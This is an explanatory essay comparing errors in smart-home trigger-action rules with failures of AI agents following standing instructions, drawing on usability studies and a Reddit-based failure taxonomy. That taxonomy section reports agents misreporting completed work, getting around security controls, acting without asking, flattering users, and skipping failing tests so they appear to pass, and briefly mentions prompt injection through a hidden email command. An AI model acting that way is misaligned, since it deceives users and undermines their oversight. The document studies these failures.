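# What errors in smart-home rules teach about giving natural-language instructions to AI agents

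## Trigger-action rules and agents that control a computer

Trigger-action programming automates devices and online services with short rules of the form "if this happens, then do that". A homeowner might write a rule that turns on the porch light when a car pulls into the drive, and an office worker might write one that copies every new email attachment into a cloud folder. Software then runs the rule automatically each time the event occurs. The web service IFTTT (short for "if this, then that") made the form popular, and *FARM* (Badalov and Yoon, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 services on it. Zapier, Microsoft Power Automate and Apple Shortcuts offer versions of the same form. In the home, platforms such as Samsung's SmartThings and the open-source Home Assistant run rules for lamps, locks, thermostats and sensors.

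Trigger-action rules exist for people who do not program. Since about 2014, researchers have studied how such people write these rules and have catalogued the resulting bugs, conflicts and security holes. People can now also delegate tasks to an agent, which here means a language model that carries out tasks by choosing and using software tools. Its user can write standing instructions, which stay in force for future occasions, in ordinary sentences. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the spread of such agents to early 2026 and the open-source agent OpenClaw. It reports that within weeks of OpenClaw's release, hundreds of thousands of people were connecting it to messaging platforms, email, calendars and file systems. Users can naturally type "When this happens, do that" to such an agent, and that instruction looks a lot like a trigger-action rule.

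### The parts of a rule

A full rule has the form "if a trigger occurs, while conditions hold, then do an action", as in "if the front door opens, while nobody is home, then send me a message". The trigger, the door opening, is an event, which happens at a moment. The condition, nobody being home, is a state, which lasts for a period. The action, sending the message, runs only if the condition holds when the trigger occurs. The door being open, unlike the door opening, would also be a state.

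The software that runs such rules is called a rule engine, and a typical one follows the same steps every time. In the example, when the door sensor reports a change, the engine finds every rule whose trigger matches the report, then checks each rule's conditions at that instant. If a family member's phone still registers as at home, the engine does nothing and doesn't check the rule again until the door next opens. If the house is empty, the engine sends the message.

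When a rule joins online services, its author also has to decide which of the trigger's data goes where. IFTTT calls the data that a trigger gives out "ingredients" and the blanks in an action "fields". A rule that saves tagged Facebook photos to Dropbox must put the photo's web address, an ingredient, into the field where Dropbox expects a file. Badalov and Yoon worked with 1,724 trigger functions and 1,287 action functions, which make about 2.2 million possible pairs, though each pair does only one narrow thing. The trigger's data passes to the action service, but neither service receives the other's login credentials.

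### Why the form seemed to suit non-programmers

Much of the early optimism about trigger-action rules goes back to a study that Blase Ur, Elyse McManus, Melwyn Pak Yong Ho and Michael Littman presented in April 2014 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Three of the four worked or studied at Brown University, which announced that their surveys and experiments had shown such rules to be a "powerful and intuitive" way of talking to smart-home gadgets (Brown University, 2014).

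The usability test behind that judgement had 226 online participants and ten programming tasks. The researchers compared a simple interface, which joined one trigger to one action, with a more expressive one that allowed several of each. They found no significant difference in performance between the two, which is encouraging for designers who worry that each added feature will shut out some of a tool's intended users.

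The test found no significant difference, but this does not show that none exists. More importantly, the participants wrote rules for tasks that somebody else had already worked out. The test did not measure how well people decide what they want from a house, put it into words and then live for months with a dozen rules at once. The following year Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, pointed out that IFTTT already had millions of users and that earlier proposals for richer rules had neglected a key distinction between events and states. Later work catalogued other errors.

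### How an agent differs from a rule engine

Host control is an agent's ability to run commands, change files and use applications and accounts on a user's computer. OpenClaw has this ability through its tools, which include ones for running commands and for reading, writing and editing files, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. A user can confine these tools to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the machine. But sandboxing is off by default, and commands run without prompts on the machine that hosts the agent, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. An agent set up this way can reach whatever the tools and accounts on that machine can reach, whereas an IFTTT rule can use only the two services it names.

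The two also differ in what they do with the user's words. A rule engine applies fixed semantics to a form that the user filled in, and whatever the form has no box for, the rule cannot contain. An agent takes free text. One of the sample instructions in OpenClaw's *Standing orders* puts the agent in charge of a weekly report, to compile and send each Friday, and tells it to "only escalate if something looks wrong". No rule engine could run that last clause. Its author would first have to pick a figure from a menu and type in a limit. The agent accepts the clause as it stands, and the model decides on the day what counts as looking wrong. (The same page has a longer version of the order, in which the developers do supply a limit: the agent should escalate if a figure lies more than two standard deviations from the norm.)

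Zhu and colleagues describe how such agents choose their steps in a loop. The model writes a thought about the current situation, then picks an action, which is a call to one of its tools. The tool's output, called an observation, is added to the text that the model reads before its next thought. The cycle repeats until the model judges the task complete or concludes that it cannot proceed, so nobody lists the steps in advance. If a folder has moved, a fixed script that names the old location will usually fail, while an agent may search for the folder, create a new one or stop and report. This flexibility is most of the appeal, but it also means that the person who wrote the instruction did not choose the commands that carry it out. According to Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, the defining property of language-model agents is that they convert instructions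 into executable tool calls with no human in between.

A language model can also be used only to write an ordinary rule. Badalov and Yoon built a system that takes a sentence, retrieves candidate triggers and actions, and uses several language-model components to choose among them and fill in the fields. An ordinary rule engine can run the result. If the model misreads the sentence, it does so once, and the user can inspect the resulting rule. When an agent has a standing instruction, the model may interpret the sentence again on every occasion. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* describes an "isolated" kind of job that begins each run in a fresh session, without the conversation from earlier runs. The model may therefore read "looks wrong" differently this Friday than it did last Friday, though how often this happens would have to be measured.

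### Instruction files and scheduled checks

An agent that begins with a fresh session usually gets its standing instructions from an instruction file, a text file that it reads before or while it works. OpenClaw loads one named AGENTS.md at the start of every session. Its developers advise users to include in each standing order its scope, triggers, approval gates (what a human must sign off first) and escalation rules (when to stop and ask). In their sample order for looking after a computer, the agent restarts a failed service by itself but alerts the owner if the restart fails twice or if free disk space drops below 10%.

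The first two items on that list have counterparts in a trigger-action rule. Approval gates and escalation rules mostly do not, because a rule engine has no discretion for them to restrain. They are also a weaker restraint than a form, which can make an option unavailable by leaving it out of a menu, while a prohibition in a text file works only if the model reads it as intended and follows it. Ge examined another of OpenClaw's instruction files, which sets out the agent's character and boundaries, and classed its limits as soft constraints because they hold only through the model's interpretation of the text.

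An instruction file does not start anything, either. OpenClaw's developers warn that "standing orders without triggers become suggestions", and they tell users to pair each order with a scheduled job, which starts the agent at set times without the user. On first setup, OpenClaw creates a job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes. Earlier versions used a separate mechanism called a heartbeat, and OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains how the developers have since moved it into ordinary scheduled jobs. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* uses the same word for a recurring instruction that fires inside an existing conversation whenever that conversation is idle, with the agent still able to see everything said so far.

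These runs often happen while the user is asleep or busy. OpenClaw's isolated jobs run on the explicit understanding that no one is present to clarify or approve, and that the agent's final reply must be the finished work, not a plan or a question. If the instruction left something open, the model has to settle it alone or report it as a failure.

Agent products still include parts of a rule engine. OpenClaw can run a fixed command on a schedule without using a model, and so can Hermes, the agent from Nous Research. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* also describes condition scripts, small programs that check something as often as every 30 seconds and start the agent only when the result is positive. A programmer might use one to watch the automated tests on a piece of code and start the agent when a result changes. The trigger then has the fixed semantics of a rule, while the action is open-ended.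 Zhu and colleagues built four modes into their own framework for the same purpose, which is to keep the cost of running a model in proportion to the reasoning a job requires. The modes are a notification alone, a script, an agent, and a script followed by an agent.

OpenClaw has moved partly back towards explicit triggers. It once had an experimental feature that extracted follow-up tasks from conversations and delivered them later, without the user having scheduled anything. The developers removed it in version 2026.8.1, according to OpenClaw's *Automation*, and now direct users to jobs whose schedule and instructions they choose themselves. Errors tied to fixed triggers can therefore still occur in products that still use a rule-like trigger to start an agent.

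### Four instructions and the question they raise

Suppose that someone runs an agent with host control on a personal computer, where it can also use their email, their calendar and a spreadsheet of payments. They give it four standing instructions:

1. "When the disk is nearly full, clear out old downloads."
2. "When an invoice arrives by email, save it to Downloads and add it to the payments sheet."
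3. "While I am in a meeting, mute notifications."
4. "Back up Documents every night at 11."

A human assistant would probably accept all four instructions without comment, and the agent will take them as written. A rule engine could not run any of them until someone turned each into triggers, conditions and filled-in fields.

People made errors in writing rules for different reasons, so switching to free text may not fix them all. Some errors came from the form used to write the rules. A menu might show two options that looked alike but behaved differently, or have no place for an exception that the author had in mind. These errors may disappear with the menu. But an author could also leave out something that seemed too obvious to mention, write two sensible rules that conflicted when both were active, or connect an account that gave the rule more authority than it needed. The form did not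 cause these errors, so replacing it with free text would not obviously prevent them.

Badalov and Yoon's results suggest that the wording of a request still matters when users no longer fill in a form. Their system picked the right trigger and the right action for 81% of clearly worded requests, but for only 62% of ambiguous ones. These figures measure how well the system turned sentences into rules. An agent with host control can also look at the disk, open the calendar or read last month's entries in the payments sheet before it acts, and may recover some of what the request left out. But it can also act on a wrong guess with full access to the user's accounts. The question is which of the rule writers' errors disappear with the form, and which return because they began in the user's statement, the combination of instructions or the authority granted.

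## The kinds of error found in rules and in agents' work

Working out which errors disappear with the rule format requires a list of errors. In 2019, two research groups independently published lists for trigger-action rules. A group from Microsoft and the Georgia Institute of Technology published a list for agents in October 2026, based on users' complaints. The lists are hard to compare because those for rules cover mistakes that users make, while the one for agents covers what agents do wrong.

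### Nine errors in rules

Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner (2019), in *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces*, gathered nine classes of error from earlier work, including Huang and Cakmak's study of events and states. They counted something as an error when the platform's behaviour differed from what the user intended, and they left out bugs in the platforms themselves. These are the nine, with their examples slightly shortened:

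- Missing reversal: a rule turns the lights on at 6 p.m., and no rule turns them off.
- Conflict between rules: one rule locks all the doors at night and another unlocks the door when someone comes home, so after a late arrival the door could be in either state.
- Chaining: one rule sends an email to the user's own address, which sets off another rule that waits for new email.
- Event+event: "If I arrive at work and it is 9 a.m., email me" works only for someone who arrives exactly at 9.
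- State+state: "If the door is open and the light is on" doesn't settle whether the action runs once or keeps running while both states last.
- Missing trigger: "If it is 11 p.m., turn off the porch light" leaves the owner to come home to a dark porch after a late night out.
- Missing action: a rule locks the front and back doors at 9 p.m. but not the basement door.
- Secrecy violation: a rule copies each private message into a public Facebook post.
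- Integrity violation: a rule turns on a smart light whenever anyone in the area posts a photo on Instagram, so strangers can control the light.

Strictly speaking, the author of the porch rule left out a condition, because the missing words, "and I am home", describe a state. Rules can also form a chain through their physical effects. A rule that turns up the thermostat will eventually warm the room, which may trigger another rule based on temperature. This is harder to foresee than the email example, because neither rule's text mentions the other.

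In all nine cases, the rule engine does what the rules state. For example, an engine that locks two doors at 9 p.m. and leaves the basement open is working correctly if the rule names only those two doors. The error is in a rule, in the combination of rules, or in a connection that the user should not have made.

Other mistakes come from the notation. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) catalogues faults in the configuration files that Home Assistant users write. Some users break the file's formatting rules. Others supply the wrong data for a command, and the entire automation fails. A person who gives an agent a plain sentence can't make these mistakes, although the agent might if it writes such a file itself. But the catalogue also includes "missing predicates", which have nothing to do with file formats. In these cases, an automation acts without first checking something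 it should have checked, as in the porch light example.

### What eight products allowed

Palekar and colleagues checked whether products on sale protected people from these errors. Two of them used a shared set of example rules to independently assess eight products: Amazon Alexa, automate.io, Google Home, IFTTT, Microsoft Flow (since renamed Power Automate), SmartRules, Stringify and Zapier. They used the versions public on January 21, 2019. For each error, they recorded whether the product allowed it, actively prevented it, or made it impossible only because the product lacked a feature the error requires. They settled disagreements by discussion and further checks.

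| Error | Products that allowed it | Products without the necessary feature | Products that blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing reversal | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict between rules | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Secrecy violation | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrity violation | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Chaining | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Missing action | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Missing trigger | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Event+event | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| State+state | 0 | 6 | 2 |

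No product prevented all nine errors. Only Stringify and SmartRules actively blocked any, and they blocked only the event+event and state+state combinations. Stringify showed an error message when the user tried to save such a rule. SmartRules offered only two templates, "if any of these events happens" and "while all of these states hold", so its users could not write the faulty combinations.

In the middle column, Palekar and colleagues recorded the missing trigger as impossible in IFTTT because it allowed only one trigger per rule. But because of the same limit, a homeowner who wanted the porch light to stay on until everyone was home could not write that rule, and the light would still go out at 11. The researchers similarly warn that leaving out features also limits what a platform can do for its users.

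Of the 72 pairings of an error with a product, the error was possible in 46 and impossible in 22 because the product lacked a feature. The designers had built in a check in only 4. An agent that accepts free text loses most of the accidental protection in those 22 cases, but it lets homeowners give instructions that those products couldn't express.

The researchers tested what the products permitted but did not watch anybody use them, so the table can't show how often people make each error or which errors do the most damage.

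### Detecting an error without knowing what the user wanted

The designers blocked only two of the nine classes of error, partly because most of the others are errors only if the user didn't intend them. Palekar and colleagues divided the classes by what software could do about them on its own.

Software can detect and prevent event+event and state+state rules by checking only which kinds of trigger the user has combined, without any information about the rule's purpose.

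Software can detect patterns that suggest missing reversals, conflicts, chaining, secrecy violations or integrity violations, but it cannot determine whether they are mistakes. The owner of a rule that sends photos to Facebook may want them there, and a light that comes on automatically with no rule to turn it off may belong to someone who prefers to use the switch. Blocking every such pattern would also block many rules that work as their authors intended.

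Software of this kind cannot detect missing triggers or missing actions. The rule that locks two doors is complete as far as its logic goes. Only someone who knows that the house also has a basement door, and that the owner wants it locked at night, can tell that something is missing.

Later evidence supports the claim that many flagged patterns are errors only if the user didn't intend them. McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, surveyed 447 people about the kinds of techniques that rule-checking tools use, and found that participants did not necessarily regard the patterns these tools flag as undesirable. The researchers also asked participants to write policies, general statements of what should or should not happen in the home. In some scenarios more than 90% wrote an appropriate policy, and in others nobody did.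 So a tool that needs to know the user's intent cannot always learn it by asking the user to write it down.

For errors that depend on intent, Palekar and colleagues proposed, but did not test, several ways to find out what the user meant. A platform could compare a new rule with a large collection of other people's rules. If most people with a rule that turns a light on in the evening also have one that turns it off, the platform could suggest adding the second rule. It could also ask a concrete question, such as whether the door should be locked or unlocked at 9 p.m., and compare the answer with what the rule would do. The researchers expected people to tire of too many prompts, and they did not know how to pick the few questions most likely to expose an error.

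The division applies only partly to agents. Checking for an event+event rule is simple because "the door opens" and "the door is open" are separate entries in a menu. When the instruction is a sentence, software first has to work out which one the writer meant, and it may get that wrong. Missing actions, however, could be easier for an agent to catch. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people usually want, which is roughly the information Palekar and colleagues hoped to get from a collection of rules, so an agent might ask about the basement door unprompted. This is an inference from how such models are trained, and even a good guess about most people can be wrong about a particular household.

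### Whether people can see the error themselves

If software has to ask users whether something is a mistake, they must be able to recognise one. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues, 2019) tested something close to this. Blase Ur and Michael Littman worked on both this paper and the 2014 usability study.

They first set out the different ways a rule system could handle time, then identified ten classes of bug in three families. The first family concerns control flow (what runs and in what order), the second concerns timing, and the third comes from users' inaccurate expectations. Palekar and colleagues, working at the same time, described the classes as similar to their own.

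In an online study, the researchers assigned each of 153 participants to one way of handling time and asked them to predict what each of a series of rules would do. The researchers had written the rules, and half contained a bug from one of the ten classes. For most of the classes, a bug made it harder to predict correctly what the rule would do.

Participants were to some extent bound to mispredict the buggy rules, because those rules do surprising things. But they had the full text of each rule in view, and this did not make up for the bug. That matters for any safeguard in which people are shown their rule and asked to approve it. The participants were reading somebody else's rules, though. Someone who wrote a rule knows what it is for and might spot a discrepancy sooner, or might read into it whatever they had meant to write.

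Predicting what an agent will do with "clear out old downloads" may be even harder, since the model can interpret the instruction differently from one run to the next.

### What users report about agents

Research on agents' errors has started from complaints. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studies "agentic delegation failures", which it defines as cases in which an agent, acting on a user's behalf, departs from the user's expectations of how it should carry out the task. By this definition, an agent can finish the job and still fail, for instance by changing files it shouldn't have.

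The MANDATE taxonomy sorts failures described in Reddit posts into 23 categories in seven groups. Its developers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. To draft the categories, they read posts from each community until they had found 15 that described a failure, 120 in total. They then used a language model, GPT-5.1, to search larger samples for failures that fitted none of these categories, and added six more categories after reviewing its suggestions.

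The same model then labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 instances of failure across 4,367 posts. To check its work, two of the researchers labelled 95 posts without seeing the model's labels. Averaged over the categories, the model was right about 95% of the time when it reported a failure, but it found only about 66% of the failures the researchers had found. The totals therefore probably leave out many failures in the collection.

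| Group | Share of the 6,623 instances | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | kept running without progress (15.4%), used far more time or money than the task warranted (9.1%), stopped before finishing (4.5%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | broke an explicit instruction (13.0%), departed from the expected or agreed procedure (11.5%), made a plan that did not fit the task (1.8%), kept to a plan that events had overtaken (0.5%) |
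| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | misreported its own actions (10.3%), the state of files or services (3.2%), its tools (3.1%) or its references (0.8%) |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | did work outside the task (7.5%), took a consequential step without asking (4.2%), got around a security control (1.3%), asked needlessly (1.2%), acted outside its role (0.8%), delegated too much to other agents (0.6%) |
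| Social norms | 6.8% | was overconfident (3.6%), gave in to the user against the evidence (1.4%), flattered or apologised too much (1.3%), overrated its own work (0.5%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | disclosed data to people or tools that should not have had it |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | met the measure of success while missing its purpose |

One user's complaint illustrates the last row. The user had asked an agent to make some failing software tests pass, and the agent marked the tests so the computer would skip them.

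The researchers excluded outages, general grumbling, and complaints that an agent was not good enough at a task. The table is therefore about conduct, and it would not include an agent that honestly tried to fix a program and couldn't.

The mix of complaints changed over the 18 months. Failures of adherence fell from 31.4% of the instances to 20.7%, while failures of termination and resource use grew as a share. Mittal and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that models became better at following instructions and that users responded by giving them longer jobs, which left more room for waste. Because the shares must add up to 100%, when one falls, others must rise, so neither trend shows whether agents failed more or less often overall.

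### How often users meet these failures, and which they notice

People post on Reddit about things that annoy or surprise them, so Mittal and colleagues followed up with a survey of 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. They first asked participants to recall a time when an agent had let them down. They then described five categories, with a short scenario for each, and asked whether anything similar had happened to them. Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice.

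Participants did not readily recall the failures they had encountered. Only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure without help, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. After reading the scenarios, participants between them recognised all 23. The clearest example is excessive flattery and apology, which nobody had mentioned unprompted, although 13 of the 16 people who rated it had encountered it.

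Reddit reports were no better a guide to how common a failure is. Flattery and apology made up only 1.3% of the failures reported there. Across all 23 categories, a failure's share of the Reddit reports had almost no relation to the proportion of participants who had experienced it (the rank correlation was 0.031, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). The percentages in the table therefore do not measure how often failures occur. The 10.3% for misreported actions, for example, does not mean that one task in ten, or one agent in ten, produces a false report.

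The survey's figures are rough, because only 14 to 17 people rated each category, but some of the differences are large. Fifteen of 17 had seen an agent give in to them against the evidence, and 11 of 17 had seen one keep running without making progress, while only 1 of 14 had known an agent to expose information. Mittal and colleagues found that the best-established research fields tended to cover failures that fewer participants had encountered. They found only three papers that proposed a remedy for agents that keep running without making progress, and none dealt with an agent working on behalf of a user.

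Participants tended to judge the more serious failures harder to notice. The rank correlation between a category's average severity and noticeability was -0.61, which is strong for ratings of this kind. Getting around a security control had the highest severity, at 4.24 on a scale of 1 to 5. It was among the failures that were both severe and hard to notice, along with taking consequential steps without asking and misreporting completed work.

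If more serious failures are also harder to notice, that is a problem for anyone who relies on spotting trouble as it happens. But participants were judging scenarios, and nobody measured how long failures took to be noticed. People who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible. A category of failure that few participants had experienced could therefore seem more serious and harder to notice than it is, which may explain part of the correlation. There is also a bias in the other direction, because people can't report failures they never noticed. Five people out of 17 had seen an agent get around a security control, but it may have happened to others too.

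The study also leaves out many kinds of user. Most of the posts came from communities about coding or running language models on one's own hardware. The researchers looked for communities about other uses, such as writing and administrative work, but those they found had fewer than 100 members and little activity. In the survey, 45% of participants worked in software engineering and 32% in research, and nearly all used agents very often. Someone who asks an agent to file invoices and mute notifications may run into different problems, and may be slower to recognise them.

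### Lining up the catalogues

Suppose the agent with the instruction "When the disk is nearly full, clear out old downloads" deletes a folder that its user still needed. Under Palekar and colleagues' scheme, the user's error was leaving out a condition, such as "unless I have opened it this month". If the user complains on Reddit, Mittal and colleagues' classifier will probably record that the agent took a consequential step without asking. Both descriptions fit, but the remedy for the first is a better instruction, while the remedy for the second is an agent that checks before it deletes.

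The catalogues differ in this way because the researchers chose at the start which errors to count. Palekar and colleagues excluded faults in the platform, so every error on their list is the user's. Mittal and colleagues told their classifier that the subject of a failure "is always the agent, not the user", and that it should lean towards recording no failure in doubtful cases. A post in which someone admitted writing a muddled instruction would not have counted. The absence of user errors from the 2026 taxonomy is therefore not evidence that people have stopped making them.

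Some classes of error in rules are similar to those in agents' work. The closest match is between secrecy violations in rules and exposure of information by agents, since in both cases private data reaches people who should not have it. One Reddit user described an agent that replied with real customers' names and reservation times. The person who writes a rule links the private source to the public destination, perhaps without thinking it through, whereas an agent may disclose the data through steps it chose itself.

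A missing action in a rule resembles an agent stopping before it has finished, since both leave part of the job undone. A missing condition resembles several of the failures of authority, because something happens that the user would have ruled out if they had thought of it. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) use "over-automation" for an action that happened when it shouldn't have and "under-automation" for one that should have happened but didn't. Both symptoms occur with agents as well as with rules, but the causes are less alike in the two cases, and a remedy has to deal with the cause.

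A large part of the agent taxonomy has no counterpart among the rule errors. The most important case is the false report of completed work. In one of the survey's scenarios, which a language model wrote from real posts, an agent reports that it has created one file and updated three others, but the new file is empty and the other three have not changed. A rule engine may fail to run a rule, and its log may be hard to read, but it doesn't produce a confident description of work it never did. Agents may also flatter their users or put off explicit instructions, which rule engines don't do. The advice about writing better rules wasn't meant for these problems, and even a perfectly clear instruction might not prevent them.

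Conversely, the agent taxonomy has no category for contradictory instructions, missing reversals, chaining, badly combined events and states, or integrity violations. Some of these errors may appear in it under other names. If two standing instructions conflict, the agent has to break one of them, and the user may report only that it ignored an instruction. Two jobs that keep triggering each other would look like an agent that keeps running without making progress. In an attack known as prompt injection, an agent might send out private data because it obeyed a command hidden in an email. The user would see the leak but might never learn about the email.

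A collection of posts drawn mostly from coding communities is a poor place to look for conflicts and chains. Much coding work with an agent is a single task that the user starts and then watches. Conflicts and chains arise only when several instructions stay in force together, often for weeks, and the agent may act on them when nobody is watching.

When Mittal and colleagues asked survey participants what they would do differently in the longer term, the most common answer was to change their instructions. This made up 36% of the measures proposed by those who had experienced the failure in question. One participant had begun "being very explicit about scope boundaries". This doesn't prove that the earlier instructions were at fault, since extra wording can also make up for a weakness in the model. But someone who adds a standing instruction after each failure will end up with a long list,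 which creates more chances for errors that come from combining instructions.

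## Saying when the agent should act

Only one of the four sample instructions, the nightly backup, names a time. The others begin "when the disk is nearly full", "when an invoice arrives by email" and "while I am in a meeting", so the software has to work out when to act. People who wrote trigger-action rules had trouble specifying when a rule should run, even with a menu of every possible trigger, often because they confused events with states.

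### Why the moment is unclear

In a doctoral thesis on how non-programmers understand rules, Margherita Andrao illustrates the problem with a rule that should switch on the kitchen light if it is dark outside and somebody is in the room. One reader pictures a person walking into the kitchen at night, and another pictures someone already cooking when dusk falls. An engine that acts only when someone walks in won't switch on the light for the cook. An engine could also keep switching the light on while both conditions are true, so anyone who turned it off by hand would soon see it come back on.

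"When it's dark" can mean at dusk or all night. In ordinary speech, people rarely have to specify which, because a listener usually picks the sensible meaning without noticing the other. Software has to choose one, and how well it can do so depends on which triggers the rule's author has combined.

A rule that requires two events almost never works, because both would have to happen at the same instant. A rule for "when the front door opens and when it starts to rain" would need a window of, say, five minutes to be useful, but the rule doesn't specify how long the window should be or whether the order of the events matters.

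Two states do overlap, but for a period, and the rule doesn't say when in that period to act, or how often.

A rule that combines an event with a state makes clear when to act, because the event fixes the moment. The author still has to decide which condition is the event. Covering both kitchen scenes takes two rules, one for when someone enters while it is dark and one for when it gets dark while someone is there.

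Rough and Quigley (2017), in *TAPping into Mental Models with Blocks*, recommend this form, one event with any number of states. They built it into Jeeves, a tool in which users assemble rules from visual blocks, and shaped the blocks so that two events cannot fit together. The shapes did not prevent every error. When they asked 10 people with little or no programming experience to make a rule that turned on a Bluetooth sensor when someone came home, some chose a trigger or a condition with the sensor's name on it instead of the action they needed.

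### How long the action lasts

Huang and Cakmak also divided actions by how long they last and how they end. An instantaneous action, such as sending a message, is over at once. An extended action, such as brewing coffee, takes a while and then finishes by itself. A sustained action, such as turning on a light, lasts until something else ends it.

The harm a badly timed trigger does depends on the action. *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development* (Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues, 2022) repeats an example from Brackenbury and colleagues' study of bugs, a rule that orders a pizza if its author is less than a mile from a pizza shop. If the engine treats being within a mile as a state and checks it repeatedly, it keeps ordering pizzas. A rule that keeps turning on a light does no harm, because the light is already on.

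The sample instructions include all three kinds of action. Adding a row to the payments sheet is instantaneous, so repeating it leaves a duplicate row. The backup is an extended action, and a second run might start before the first has finished. Muting notifications is a sustained action, so something also has to unmute them.

Huang and Cakmak ran two user studies to see how much these distinctions matter. In one, people interpreted existing rules inconsistently. In the other, people made errors when creating rules to produce a given behaviour. The inconsistency is a particular problem for designers because no default reading of an ambiguous rule will suit everyone. Andrao reports that Huang and Cakmak advised designers to keep events and states apart both inside the system and on the screen, with different conjunctions and verbs and with matching labels, colours or shapes.

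### Whether different words help

Zancanaro and colleagues tested the advice about conjunctions on 30 students from a psychology department in Italy, none of whom had programmed before. Each student read six smart-home scenarios. Each scenario gave a goal and one or two rules meant to achieve it, and the student chose from four possible outcomes. Half of each student's rules used "if" for both the event and the states, and the other half used "when" for the event and "while" for the states.

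The students answered correctly 79% of the time with "when" and "while", and 64% with "if". Both versions showed events and states in different colours, so the wording helped even readers who could already tell them apart.

The researchers also varied the tutorial. Half of the students read that the system checks its rules repeatedly, and the other half read a simpler description. The fuller explanation made no significant difference overall (76% correct against 68%), but it may have helped with the scenarios that contained a bug. In the buggy scenarios with "if" rules, 7 of the 15 students who read the fuller explanation answered correctly, against 2 of the 15 who didn't.

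The students' confidence is more worrying than their accuracy. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in every condition, including the one in which they were right only 60% of the time. People who misread a rule this confidently are unlikely to ask for help.

*SENSATION* (Desolda, Greco and colleagues, 2021) studied people writing rules instead of reading them. It tested a tool, also called SENSATION, with a "when" part that takes exactly one event and a "while" part that takes any number of states. The tool shows only the suitable options for each part. The study compared it with an earlier tool that did not separate events from states. Each of the 38 participants, students with some programming experience, used both tools for four tasks. They scored 2 for a correct rule, 1 for a partly correct one and 0 for a failure.

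The average score was 1.19 with SENSATION and 0.98 with the older tool. On a task about keeping rain out of the house while the owner was away, SENSATION raised the score only from 0.34 to 0.70, so many people still failed. Another task asked for a rule to ensure that "with the alarm on, there must be no open windows", the kind of instruction people often type to agents. The rule has to treat the alarm as both an event (someone turns it on) and a state (it is on when a window opens). Many participants found the wording ambiguous, and average scores on this task were about the same with both tools.

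These results seemed to favour "when" and "while". A later study, *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2025), asked 85 non-programmers which words they preferred for events and states, and tested which words helped them tell the two apart. Participants tended to prefer "when" for events and "while" for states, but "when" seemed to help them distinguish the two no more than "if" did. The form of the verb also mattered.

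The two findings are compatible if the word "while" was mainly responsible for the earlier study's result. Andrao's thesis cites language research which found that "while" suited long occurrences better, whereas "when" suited both long and short ones. So a reader who sees "while" attached to one half of a rule can guess that the other half is the event. This explanation is a guess, and the two studies also gave people different tasks.

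Verbs can clearly distinguish events ("becomes dark") from states ("is dark"), but when one research group built a rule editor around "becomes" and "is", some of the 18 people they interviewed found the language unnatural. Andrao lists other phrases that designers have mostly ignored, such as "as soon as" for events and "as long as" for states. Someone typing to an agent can use these without a special interface. All these experiments tested human readers, though, and a language model may respond to the same words differently. RuleBot, a chatbot that relied partly on "if", "when" and "while" to tell events from states, confused the two in 20 of the 40 rules that users made with it in an early test.

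### The nearly full disk

The instruction "When the disk is nearly full, clear out old downloads" has the same ambiguity. Suppose the disk holds 500 GB, "nearly full" means more than 450 GB in use, and a program checks the disk at regular intervals. Five checks in a row show 449, 451, 452, 448 and 451 GB in use.

| Check | Reading | Act on crossing 450 GB | Act whenever above 450 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
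| 1 | 449 GB | no | no |
| 2 | 451 GB | yes | yes |
| 3 | 452 GB | no | yes |
| 4 | 448 GB | no | no |
| 5 | 451 GB | yes | yes |

In this sentence, "when" can mean either the event of crossing the threshold or the state of being above it. The agent clears the downloads twice under the first reading and three times under the second.

Which reading is better depends on the action. If the agent sends a warning, most people would want it only when disk usage crosses the threshold, because they don't need a new message at every check. If the agent frees space, there is a case for acting whenever usage is above the threshold. Otherwise, if the first attempt frees too little, the agent won't try again until usage has dropped below 450 GB and risen again. But an agent that acts at every check would delete more each time, and after two or three rounds it might reach files that the user wouldn't call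 old.

Engineers often use two thresholds when readings hover around a limit. The agent could act when usage is above 450 GB, then not act again until usage had fallen below, say, 430 GB. On these five readings, it would act once. Very few users would think to include a second threshold in their instructions.

To act when a reading crosses a threshold, the software also has to store the previous reading. A rule engine normally does this, but an agent that starts each run in a fresh session has no access to the last run's findings unless they were saved. OpenClaw users can have the agent keep notes between runs in a small file. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a template in which the agent records when it last checked the email, the calendar and the weather. The template doesn't record what the agent found, so the disk reading would need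 its own entry.

The agent can also miss changes that happen between checks. If a large video takes the disk to 470 GB at 10:05 and the user deletes it at 10:20, an agent that checks at 10:00 and 10:30 won't detect it. This hardly matters for clearing downloads, but it matters more for an event that leaves no trace, such as a door that opens and closes between two checks.

An invoice does leave a trace, because the email stays in the inbox, where a later check can find it. But the agent is then looking for a state, such as an unread invoice, rather than the event of its arrival. If the user opens the email on a phone before the next check, the agent may skip it. If the agent looks at all recent invoices without recording which ones it has handled, it may enter the same payment twice, as in the pizza problem. OpenClaw's developers have guarded against one form of this repetition with a heartbeat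 prompt, which *MacAgentBench* (2026) reproduces, that tells the agent not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats".

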